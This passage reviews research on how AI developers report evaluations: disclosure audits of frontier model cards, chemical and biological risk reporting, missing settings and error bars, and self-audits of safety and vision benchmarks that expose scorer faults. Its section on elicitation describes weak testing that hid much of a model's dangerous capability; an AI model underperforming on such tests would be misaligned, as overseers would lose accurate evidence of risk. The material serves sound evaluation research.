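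The scores measure how much detail a developer gave about an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. The researchers disclose that some members of the research coalition had worked on models or evaluations in the study.

Readers of an evaluation report also need to know who did the work and under what conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, 13 by developers and seven by outside evaluators. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine items.

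Most reports explained what the evaluators had tested (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15). They gave far less detail about the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) or how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Only seven reports gave any information about access or resources. None stated when its findings would go out of date, for instance after the developer retrained the model.

Outside evaluators scored only slightly higher than developers, averaging about 1.0 compared with 0.8. All seven of their reports scored zero for information about selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Readers therefore couldn't judge from the reports how great the risk of outside influence on the findings was, though the zero scores don't show that any influence occurred. The three reports that scored above zero on this item came from developers, and mostly described arrangements with the people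 who provided human comparison scores.

Staufer and colleagues graded only what the reports disclosed, so an evaluator could get full marks for review by saying that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying this.

### Reporting on chemical and biological risks

A general scoring scheme can miss details that matter for a particular danger. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three reports from spring 2025 in which developers described tests of their own models: Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. These reports were among the most detailed at the time.

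The three researchers used STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Two analysts graded most of the evaluations independently, and all three researchers then discussed each grade. They also sent the results to the developers and considered any objections. The researchers had helped to write STREAM. Its first version came out after the three reports, so the developers could not have followed it.

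Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report and seven by none. No report gave an example question, full details of how evaluators had drawn out the model's abilities, or concrete results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reporting also varied between tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark, the Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met no more than five of 19 for any benchmark.

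According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a report must meet every criterion to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise it. All three reports fail this test, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The standard also gives credit for partial information, which is more useful to a reader deciding how far to trust a result.

A missing explanation can change what readers conclude from a result. OpenAI, for example, tested o3 on troubleshooting problems in virology, using a version of the test that asks the model to pick one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests no improvement. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version that requires the model to identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, so that it could no longer distinguish the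 models. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, but OpenAI could still have warned readers how an easier format might affect the results.

Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a test with 33 private questions about biological weapons. The report gave no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether a high score meant the model could state facts or produce a workable plan.

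These three companies disclosed more than most. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten model cards against 43 ethical requirements drawn mainly from published guidelines. All ten explained something about the model's data, training or results, but none described measures against outside attacks. Half the cards came from a group that earlier researchers had praised, so a random sample might have done worse.

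Reporting on AI agents is even more limited. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises an index of 30 leading agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 of the 30 had no published data from third-party testing. Only four agents had their own system card. A developer may have tested the underlying model, but those tests would not show how the agent behaves when it can use a browser or send email.

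### Missing settings and missing error bars

Some researchers have automated the checking to cover far more results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They used software to look for basic settings that affect a score, such as the prompt template, the randomness of the model's answers and the maximum answer length.

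At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where both a developer and an outside party reported a result, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none. Automated collection may count a setting as missing when the developer published it elsewhere, but a reader who finds only the score still lacks the information needed to repeat the evaluation.

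Organisations also rarely repeat each other's evaluations. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Two organisations can report different scores accurately if they used different settings, and the audit of cybersecurity benchmarks showed how much settings can affect results. If neither organisation publishes its settings, nobody can explain why their scores differ.

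Even a complete list of settings would not show whether a difference between two models was larger than chance alone would explain. As noted earlier, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that only 16% of benchmark articles used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty when comparing results. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, used keywords and a language model to narrow them down, and had 29 experts review the 445 that remained.

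Two reviewers independently examined 46 of the articles. Their agreement, averaged across 30 questions, was only moderate (0.52 on a version of kappa). This average doesn't measure how reliable the 16% figure is. Noting whether an article includes a statistical test is probably easier than most of the other judgements, such as whether a definition is contested.

Ulurmak and Kurban caution that the 16% figure doesn't mean all the other comparisons reflect only chance. A gap of 40 percentage points on 1,000 questions hardly needs a statistical test, but a gap of two points on 500 questions could easily be luck. The figure also covers the researchers who created benchmarks up to 2024, not the companies that use them in model reports.

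Bean and colleagues found weaknesses that error bars would not fix. In 12% of the articles, researchers relied entirely on data that happened to be available, and in another 27% they relied on it partly. Only 53% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. In the rest, even a reader who knew every setting and the exact margin of error might not know what the score meant.

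### From test results to claims of safety

Developers often conclude from their tests that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that developers usually publish the results and the conclusion but not the reasoning that connects them.

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40% on a biology test and concludes that the model is safe. To support that conclusion, the developer needs a reason to think that a dangerous model would have scored higher. It also needs to show that the evaluators got the best performance they could out of this model, a process researchers call elicitation.

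In OpenAI's report on o3, the model did well on one of four biological tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not crossed its threshold for high risk. The company did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed it.

Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. Reed and colleagues later added expert scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of the experts' scores. The experts took one of the tests in a harder format, so that comparison favours the model. Still, readers of the original report could not tell that the results were near or above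 expert level.

A model that beats experts on a written test may still be unable to help someone make a weapon, which also takes materials and practical skill. But its developer can't use that result to rule out the danger, as it might with a clearly poor one. A developer that still considers the model safe has to rely on other evidence, and Stein-Perlman complains that the reports rarely identify it.

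Anthropic's report had a similar gap. Anthropic said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Sonnet 4 remained below the company's threshold. It gave thresholds for many individual tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which results had led to its conclusions. Anthropic also pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

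Stein-Perlman's criticism of elicitation relies on several large differences in scores:

- On some of the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The evaluation organisation METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6.
- Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts.
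- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.

Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic comparison. The examples show that poor elicitation can hide a great deal of ability, but not how often this happens.

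The argument is weaker for Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results. Stein-Perlman accepts that they were low enough to suggest that the company's models were not dangerous, although it had not published its thresholds. A result far below any plausible danger level needs less explanation than one close to it.

### Replies to the criticism, and the reports of 2026

One reader replied that high thresholds were reasonable because the tests didn't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model could do very well on them and still be of limited use to an attacker. This argument could fill the gap in the developers' reasoning, but the developers would have to make it themselves and provide evidence for it. The same reader agreed that Anthropic's failure to explain its reasoning was a problem.

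Another asked who should decide what counts as a good evaluation, since a critic's standard can be as arbitrary as a company's. This is a fair objection to ranking evaluations by quality. It applies less to asking developers to explain their own conclusions, because they can do that without agreeing on a common standard.

Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic to the developers. They accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh many pieces of evidence instead of relying on one score. They suggest that the company publish in advance an example of the results that would indicate a higher risk, without promising to follow it mechanically. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally, so publishing them would be a fairly small step.

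Stein-Perlman is unsure how much these evaluations matter, because he does not expect their results to affect companies' decisions much. If he is right, clearer reports would do more to help outsiders understand a release than to change it.

Some reporting had changed by 2026. Anthropic's April 2026 policy, Vishwarupe and colleagues note, commits the company to publish risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to give outside reviewers a private version. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that month, readers had a technical report, a risk assessment, and independent evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research centre CETaS. But key parts of the risk report remained redacted, many of the capability tests relied on Anthropic's internal methods, and outsiders still could not reproduce the results behind the company's safety claims.

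Simula's later review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, similarly found that some headline results depended on private evaluation methods, large computing budgets, or settings that Anthropic's public service doesn't offer. But the card had more information on comparisons between models, and on possible contamination from test material in the training data, than the OpenAI and Google cards that Simula reviewed. The information on contamination is progress, because Vishwarupe and colleagues report that in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave developers an average of 40 out of 100, no major developer had adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

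These examples show that more outside review is possible, but they mostly concern one company, and nobody has repeated the 2025 STREAM comparison on the 2026 reports. It is therefore unclear whether the industry as a whole now explains its conclusions better.

### How often missing details hide a false claim

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audits a narrower kind of claim, that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its internal numbers less precisely, and developers often say that the loss of quality is "negligible". The audit gives some idea of how missing details relate to poor evidence.

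To test such a claim, one first has to decide how large a difference would still be negligible. The number of questions needed then depends on this margin, m, and on d, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

The constant 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the models equivalent to 5%. Singh gives 0.842 as the value for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the models are equally accurate. But the models must pass two tests, one for a loss of accuracy and one for a gain, so the chance is about 60%, and reaching 80% would take about 39% more questions. With a margin of two percentage points and disagreement on 13% of questions, Singh's formula requires about 2,010 questions. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

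Singh fixed the audit's rules before calculating any verdicts and found 16 eligible claims in research papers, model cards and vendors' documents. Singh used two separate language-model sessions to extract the details, and a person resolved the differences between their results. None of the 16 sources had stated a margin in advance or released the individual answers needed to recheck the comparison. Five lacked the information needed for Singh's calculation or used a measure that didn't fit it.

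By Singh's formula, ten of the other 11 evaluations had enough questions for a two-point margin across the middle half of the disagreement rates that Singh drew from comparable public results. The eleventh had 1,838 questions and needed about 2,010 under the main estimate, but it would have had enough under a slightly lower one. All 16 sources lacked important details, so missing details were not a reliable sign that a test was too small. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false.

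The number of evaluations that were too small also depended on Singh's decisions about which margin applied and which claims qualified. As Singh changed these, the count went from one to five, then to four, and finally back to one. Singh published this history, so readers can see how sensitive the headline count was.

Sometimes an audit finds false numbers. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) compared a medical benchmark's intended procedure with the files its creators had released. The two differed in the prompts, images, set of cases and several later steps. After recalculation, the paper corrected three published values and withdrew all claims about clinical performance, safety, model rankings and the effect of different prompts.

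Only the three values were shown to be wrong. The withdrawn claims no longer had evidence to support them, but some may still be true. Nobody can use the old files to confirm or correct these claims, because the researchers did not keep all the raw responses or record the exact identity of every model.

The 5% score in Meta's cybersecurity tests greatly understated what the model could do, so the tests did not rule out dangerous capabilities, contrary to Meta's argument. Stein-Perlman nevertheless believes the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion may have been correct even though its tests did not support it. Stanford HAI recommends asking separately what a developer claims, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two.

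No audit has established what share of published claims are false overall. To find out, an auditor would need to choose claims at random and repeat the tests behind them, but the material needed to do this isn't available for most published results. The claims that auditors can check are also unlikely to be typical, since a developer confident in its results has less reason to hide the details.

### What developers have good reason to withhold

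Publishing some evaluation details could help an attacker. A test question about a dangerous pathogen might reveal a useful step, and a full account of how evaluators got around a model's safeguards might help others do the same. Published benchmark questions can also end up in later models' training data. Developers may have commercial reasons for secrecy as well.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, observe that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they restrict access. These restrictions make it easier to misrepresent how well a system performs. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer is withholding test questions because they would be dangerous to publish or because the test is bad.

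However, security concerns can't explain much of what auditors find missing. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of questions, the margin of error or how the evaluators were paid. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could often copy other missing details, such as human comparison scores, from the benchmark's original paper.

Developers can often disclose part of more sensitive material. For example, a developer can publish one test question with the pathogen's name removed, which shows readers what kind of task the test involves without exposing the rest. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive information that isn't central to the results and restricting who can read high-risk reports. Under STREAM, a withheld detail still counts as reported if the developer explains that it withheld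 the detail for security reasons and a third party has confirmed it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a claim should depend on how much evidence others can examine. Researchers who publish their tests and code could make ordinary scientific claims. Those whose material would be dangerous to publish could show it to confidential reviewers and make a strong but qualified claim. Those who cannot share it even confidentially could still mention the result, but could not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release.

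This proposal covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and would not bind companies that publish reports on their own websites. It would also be strictest about the most dangerous tests, where the evidence may be strong but very few people can safely see it. That is a drawback, but the alternative is to let a developer base its most important safety claims on evidence that nobody outside the company has examined.

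## How audits of benchmarks go wrong

Validity audits, which test whether a benchmark measures what it should, depend on their own software, settings and scorers. These can fail in the same ways as an ordinary evaluation, including several of the 15 pipeline faults found in cybersecurity benchmarks. A faulty audit does more damage than a faulty evaluation, because people rely on audits to catch bad benchmarks and have little reason to look again once an audit has found nothing wrong.

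### The perturbation audit

In a perturbation audit, the auditor edits a benchmark's questions and checks whether the scores change only when they should. Li and colleagues ran one on five safety benchmarks and published the faults they found in their own software.

The audit tested two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 questions from each benchmark, giving ten combinations of model and benchmark. Each question received three kinds of edit. Format edits changed details such as capitalisation, spacing or the order of the options. Semantic edits rephrased the question or replaced words with synonyms. Attribute edits changed the property under test, so they differed between benchmarks.

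| Benchmark | What it tests | Attribute edit |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Whether a model repeats common misconceptions | Ask for the opposite of the original question |
| BBQ | Whether a model uses stereotypes to answer questions about people | Swap the social group |
| ToxiGen | Whether a model recognises hateful statements | Turn a toxic statement into a harmless one, or the reverse |
| CrowS-Pairs | Whether a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences | Swap the social group |
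| XSTest | Whether a model refuses safe requests that sound dangerous | Replace a safe request with an unsafe counterpart, or the reverse |

For each kind of edit, the researchers averaged the size of the change in score, ignoring whether the score went up or down. They then combined the three averages into a Contrast Selectivity Ratio, or CSR:

CSR = attribute change / max(format change, semantic change, 0.01)

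A ratio above 1 means that the score changed more with the property under test than with the surface features of the question. The 0.01 floor prevents division by zero.

At one stage of the audit, the ToxiGen results were an attribute change of 0.2, a format change of 0 and a semantic change of 0. Because the last two were 0, the formula divided 0.2 by its floor of 0.01, giving a ratio of 20. A floor of 0.001 would have given 200 and a floor of 0.1 would have given 2, so the ratio is not the strong evidence it appears to be that the benchmark responds to toxicity and ignores trivial details. The three changes also came from a broken scorer, which is one of five kinds of fault that Li and colleagues describe.

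### Edits that never reach the scorer

One format edit was meant to change the labels on the answer options. The software stored the new label style with each question, but the scorer built its own prompts without reading that setting. The model therefore received the same text before and after the edit on every TruthfulQA and BBQ question.

An edit that does nothing cannot change the score, so the benchmark would have looked very stable under changes of layout. The fault also inflates the CSR, because format changes are part of its denominator.

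The researchers found that the edit had changed none of the prompts that the scorer used on either TruthfulQA or BBQ. An obvious check would have missed this, because the edit had left only 0.2% of prompts unchanged on TruthfulQA and 1.8% on BBQ in an older part of the program. The researchers had repaired that part but not the scorer, which was in a separate file. They fixed the scorer and now recommend counting unchanged prompts in the text that it uses.

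A second version of the fault came from an edit that rephrased only questions containing certain phrases, which left between 57% and 93% of questions unchanged. The researchers added two other ways of rewording. They never solved the problem on CrowS-Pairs. Five of the six format and semantic edits changed the question that accompanies each pair of sentences, but the scorer uses only the sentences, so those edits could not affect the score.

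### Answers the software could not read

The first version of the audit let models answer in their own words and used a pattern-matching rule to find the chosen option. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, the rule found an option in 44% of the answers, and the software scored the other 56% as incorrect.

If the rule that reads a model's answers misses some of them, the score can be too low, and it can also change when the model's choices haven't. An edit to the prompt may make the model phrase its answers differently, so that the rule reads more or fewer of them. Suppose unreadable answers count as wrong and half the readable ones are right. If an edit raises the readable share from 44% to 54%, the score rises from 22% to 27%, and the auditor reports that the model is sensitive to formatting even if it chose the same options.

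Li and colleagues stopped extracting answers from free text on this benchmark. The repaired scorer compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, so it gets an answer for every question. Where an auditor has to use a pattern-matching rule, Li and colleagues suggest that the rule should extract an answer from at least 95% of responses before anyone interprets the result.

### Scorers that measure something else

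Mistral's score of 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs was the most misleading number in the audit. It meant that the model had chosen the more stereotyped sentence almost every time, though it looked like near-perfect fairness. Each item in the benchmark consists of two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the software had loaded the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.

The benchmark's own method measures the probability the model assigns to each sentence and reports how often one type of sentence gets the higher probability. No answer is counted as correct, and a score of 0.5 means no overall preference. Mistral scored 0.67 under this method.

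In one version of TruthfulQA, the loading software always put the correct options first, so a model with even a slight tendency to choose the first option would get an inflated score. Qwen scored a perfect 1.000 in an early run. It scored 0.485 after the researchers switched to a version with one correct answer and shuffled the options.

The ToxiGen fault was harder to see. The scorer was supposed to compare the probabilities that the model's next word would be "toxic" or "non-toxic", using the first token of each. But it retrieved only the 50 most likely tokens, which on most questions included neither of these. The scorer then gave both a probability of zero and defaulted to the more common category. Changing the layout or wording therefore made no difference, which explains the two zeros. The attribute edit produced a change of 0.2 because it altered the answer key while the scorer's output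 stayed the same.

The researchers had introduced this fault while repairing the first one, and found it only by looking at the raw probabilities. Once the scorer requested the two tokens directly, the CSR was 8.17 for Qwen and 11.22 for Mistral. Across the audit, the repairs changed the verdict on seven of the ten combinations.

### Broken pairs in the margin of error

Li and colleagues used a bootstrap to calculate a margin of error. The program draws 200 questions at random from the set of 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the margin of error. The old code drew the original and edited questions separately, so it could compare the original version of one question with the edited version of another.

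Keeping the pairs together matters because a question that is hard before an edit is usually hard afterwards. If X is the original score and Y is the score after the edit, then:

var(X − Y) = var X + var Y − 2cov(X, Y)

The covariance, cov(X, Y), measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. Drawing the questions separately sets it to zero.

Suppose a model gets about half of 200 questions right both before and after the edit. Each score has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 200, or 0.00125. If the calculation leaves out the covariance, the difference between the scores has a variance of 0.0025 and a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, their covariance is 0.001125, and including it reduces the variance of the difference to 0.00025 and the margin to about 3 points. A 6-point drop would then be statistically significant only if the calculation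 included the covariance.

The effect on the CSR is less predictable, since mismatched pairs distort both its numerator and its denominator. Li and colleagues give the example of a CSR of about 9.5 with an interval 26.4 wide. It comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which they dropped before the final run. They had already removed the faulty code, so there is no before-and-after comparison on the same data, and the formula is better evidence for this fault than the example is.

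### One ratio for opposite kinds of test

A competent model should change its answer when an auditor reverses the meaning of a TruthfulQA question, but a fair model should keep its answer when an auditor swaps the social group in a BBQ question. A high CSR is therefore a good sign on TruthfulQA but a bad sign on BBQ.

Qwen's attribute change on BBQ was 0.00, which gave a CSR of 0, but it got only 34% of the original three-option questions right, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers don't depend on the question, changing the social group won't affect them either. The zero therefore doesn't show that the benchmark is broken, as someone who expected a high ratio would conclude, or that the model is perfectly fair, as someone who knew the benchmark's purpose might.

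Fixing the scorer cannot resolve this, because the number is calculated correctly under either reading. The solution is to state beforehand which kind of benchmark it is and interpret the ratio accordingly.

### Six checks before a result counts

Li and colleagues turned these lessons into a gate of six checks. A result counts as confirmatory only if it passes all of them.

| Check | Pass condition | Status in the audit |
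|---|---|---|
| G1. Edits reach the scorer | Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scorer's text unchanged, and any pattern-matching rule reads at least 95% of answers | Partly in place |
| G2. Better than guessing | The original score beats a trivial baseline by at least two standard errors | In place |
| G3. Usable denominator | The larger of the format and semantic changes is at least 0.02 | In place |
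| G4. Paired uncertainty | The bootstrap keeps each question's versions together | In place |
| G5. Type of benchmark | The auditor states whether the answer should change or stay the same | Proposed |
| G6. Checked repairs | After each repair, the auditor inspects the scorer's output for every combination and adds a test that the old code fails | Proposed |

G3 would have stopped the ToxiGen ratio of 20, since both surface changes were zero. It also caught the highest ratio in the final results, a CSR of 84.86 for Mistral on XSTest. The attribute change there was 0.99, but the denominator, the larger surface change, was only 0.012, so a tiny difference in it would have changed the ratio greatly.

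The ten combinations ended up in four groups, with none in the fifth.

| Outcome | Number | Combinations | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 3 | CrowS-Pairs with both models, BBQ with Mistral | The edits missed the CrowS-Pairs scorer, and the ratio does not suit BBQ |
| Scorer not validated | 3 | ToxiGen with both models, XSTest with Qwen | The researchers had not compared the scorer with human judgement |
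| Failed G2, G3 or G4 | 2 | BBQ with Qwen, XSTest with Mistral | Both scores were too close to guessing, and XSTest also failed G3 |
| Exploratory | 2 | TruthfulQA with both models | They passed every check in place |
| Confirmatory | 0 | None | G5 and G6 were only proposals |

Li and colleagues report no confirmatory results because their procedure could not have produced any. A confirmatory result has to pass checks G5 and G6, and they had not yet built either into the procedure. They acknowledge this, and say that the two TruthfulQA results could move up once the missing checks are in place. The count of zero is therefore not evidence about the benchmarks, and citing the study as showing that "no safety benchmark passed" misreads it.

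The other counts depend partly on the order of the rules, because each combination goes into the first group that fits. Qwen's BBQ result failed a numerical check, but the ratio used in that check does not suit BBQ. Mistral's XSTest result relied on an unvalidated scorer. If the rules about benchmark and scorer problems had come first, four combinations would have been classed as ineligible, four as having unvalidated scorers, none as failed and two as exploratory.

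Separate groups are still more useful than a single verdict of "inconclusive", because they need different work. An auditor can validate a scorer by having people mark a sample of answers, but that would not fix CrowS-Pairs, where the edits to the sentences have to change.

### A published record of faults

Readers of the final results could not have guessed that a previous version contained a 0.99 for stereotyping or a ratio of 20. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a record of every fault along with their results, with eight fields for each:

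1. an identifier and the kind of fault
2. the date of discovery and how someone found it
3. every combination of model and benchmark it affected
4. what a reader would have seen in the reported numbers
5. whether it was there from the start or came in with a repair
6. the change to the code, with a test that fails on the old version
7. the main result before and after the repair
8. whether the fault is now fixed, disclosed but not fixed, or outside the scope of the audit, and why

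The auditor should also report the total number of faults, how many came from repairs, and which remain. Li and colleagues consider an entry useless to an outside checker if it lacks the fourth or seventh field, because the checker cannot tell what the wrong number was or how much it changed.

The seventh field sometimes cannot be completed, as their own dropped Llama model shows. Berriche and colleagues dealt with this in their cybersecurity audit by recording whether a fault was present separately from how much it changed the score, so they could report a fault even when no clean comparison existed.

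The record that Li and colleagues printed is less complete than their own template requires. To save space, they condensed the dates, affected combinations and most before-and-after figures, and left the full versions for a later release of code and data. They also say that three faults remain unfixed, but only two of the 11 entries are labelled unfixed. Such mistakes are easy to make in a long record, and readers can find them only because Li and colleagues published it.

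### What one self-audit can establish

Li and colleagues present their work as a case study of two models of similar size, using one prompt template. They found all five faults in this one project, which shows that the faults occur in practice, but nobody knows how common they are in other people's audits. The audit took about 26 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card, so others could repeat it on more models fairly cheaply.

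The thresholds are judgement calls. G3 requires a surface change of at least 0.02, which is less than two standard errors (about 0.07) for 200 questions and a score near 50%. The researchers tried values from 0.01 to 0.05 and got the same counts. At 0.07, Mistral's ToxiGen result would also fail G3, and at 0.1 so would Qwen's TruthfulQA result, one of the two that came closest to passing.

The CSR also ignores the direction of changes. A model that becomes less accurate for a bad reason gets the same ratio as one that responds correctly to a change of meaning. The researchers planned to have people check the direction of the changes, but dropped that part of the study. They then renamed the measure, originally called the "Construct Sensitivity Ratio", and withdrew the claims that depended on the check.

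For both models, the attribute change on TruthfulQA was exactly 1.000, a peculiarity that the gate would not catch. With 200 questions and three edits each, this means that all 600 edits changed whether the model's answer was right. Qwen originally got 103 of the questions wrong, so it must have got all 309 edited versions of those questions right. A small model is unlikely to be that consistent. A simpler explanation is that the edits reversed the answer key while the model kept choosing the same option. The researchers replaced an earlier edit that inverted the key, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether the new one has the same effect. If it does, the audit's two best results measure the answer key, and none of the six checks tests for a suspiciously perfect numerator.

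Li and colleagues also name five further kinds of fault, F6 to F10, that they left out because they had not met them in this audit:

- edits that change more than the auditor intended
- effects of the prompt template that the auditor mistakes for effects of the edit
- errors in how the software splits answer labels into tokens
- questions that get out of step with their answers when the software filters the data
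- earlier material in the model's input that affects later answers

Their list of unfixed faults suggests that they had encountered at least two. One format edit adds an instruction to the ToxiGen statements, which changes the text the model is supposed to judge. The labels "(A)" and "(B)" can also begin with the same token, so a scorer that looks only at the first token can't tell them apart. These two faults look very much like the first and third items on the list.

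### A vision audit that checked itself

A few months later, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same five questions to their own work in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*. They audited MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. Its creators had selected questions that a model should need the image to answer. The auditors ran three models on the benchmark with the images and then, as a drastic perturbation, without them.

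On 303 questions (20.2%), the models were on average as accurate without the image as with it. Many such ties will happen by chance, because with only three models the average on any question can take just four values. To estimate how many, the auditors shuffled the results from the run without images among the questions 999 times. Chance alone produced ties on 17.0% of questions, only 3.2 percentage points below the observed rate, so it would be wrong to report that a fifth of the benchmark doesn't need its images. On 164 of the 303 questions, every model was wrong both with and without the image, and on only 26 did all three models answer correctly without it.

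A second check looked for errors in MMStar's answer key by finding questions where every readable model answer chose the same option and the key marked it wrong. An early version of the software found only 12 such questions, because it had filled in some of the models' answers with the key's own letter, which hid their disagreement with the key. Once Degtiarev and colleagues stopped this, the count rose to 134, or 8.9% of the benchmark.

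The 134 questions are candidates for human review, and the answer key may be right on many of them, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 26% after shuffling.

The auditors' checks against the other known faults vary in strength. To confirm that the edit reached the models, they found transcripts in which a model's output mentioned that there was no image. They also replaced the language model that read the answers with a simple letter-matching rule, and no category's share changed by more than 2.1 points. Their evidence that the scoring was faithful is that they used the evaluation toolkit's standard method unchanged. This evidence is weaker, since several of the cybersecurity benchmarks produced absurd scores with their own released code.

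Unreadable answers also remain a problem. Removing the images raised the share of GPT-5-nano's answers with no readable option from 10.3% to 67.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. Some of the apparent benefit of having the image therefore arises because the model is more willing to guess when it has one. Degtiarev and colleagues report this and repeat the analysis without GPT-5-nano, which raises the excess over chance from 3.2 to 7.7 points. The finding that some questions gain nothing from their image still holds, but its size depends heavily on which models the auditor picks.

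They also tried the method on HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes/no questions, and again found a statistically significant excess. That result alone gave no reason for doubt, but when they used the method to predict which questions the benchmark's creators had designed to depend on the image, it did no better than chance. They concluded that the method isn't ready for yes/no questions.

### When the rubric decides the answer

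Disclosure audits avoid most of these software faults because the auditor reads documents instead of testing models. Their results depend on the rubric and on the people or models that apply it.

An audit's result can depend heavily on its scoring rubric. For *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), two coders from outside the team read system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Among other things, they checked whether each document described the effort evaluators had made to get the best performance from a model. Only 13% of the documents gave full details, but 92% at least mentioned the subject, and an auditor could truthfully report either figure. Different rubrics also account for part of the gap between Chaudhury's figure of 21% and Mahule's of 38%.

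Rubrics also have to specify which part of a long document to assess. Angulo and colleagues told their coders to use the first capability score in the main text, to avoid rewarding a developer for its best-documented test. Even with this rule, the coders picked the same benchmark in only 25 of 35 documents, so in the other ten they may have been assessing different tests.

### Coders who disagree

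The coders marked each document on eight subjects. Their agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. When one coder marked five documents again, agreement between the two attempts was 0.84. A single coder can therefore be very consistent and still produce percentages that a second coder would not. Chaudhury and Mahule each worked alone, so a second coder's marks would help a lot to show how reliable their figures are.

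Kappa can be low even when coders mostly agree. The two coders gave the same mark 79% of the time on whether documents addressed leaks of a benchmark's source material, but kappa was zero because nearly every mark was "absent" and chance alone would have produced as much agreement. They agreed only 45% of the time on whether documents gave separate scores for different groups of questions, and the rarity of marks other than "absent" can't explain agreement that low.

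Most of the serious disagreements were about when a question applied rather than what the document said. One item asked whether evaluators had prevented the model from finding the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web. After the coders received a clarification, 18 disagreements remained on that item, and ten of them were about whether the model had any way to find the answers. Angulo and colleagues have since written a rule for this but have not tested it.

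Other audits have had trouble with similar judgements. *Position* (2026) audited 30 papers on the inner workings of models. Its two coders reached a kappa of only 0.26 on whether papers disclosed their assumptions, because they disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counted. They also worked from abstracts and basic details, so they could have missed disclosures in the full text. *Frontier Lag* (2026) set a minimum kappa of 0.80 in advance for identifying the main model in each academic paper, but its coders reached 0.681. Setting the minimum in advance was good practice because it prevented the researchers from deciding afterwards that 0.681 was adequate.

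### Language models as coders

Reading hundreds of documents is slow, so auditors increasingly use language models to do it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) tests how well the models do. Caban coded 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents, checking whether each had properly measured agreement between its markers, and then had three language models code the same papers independently.

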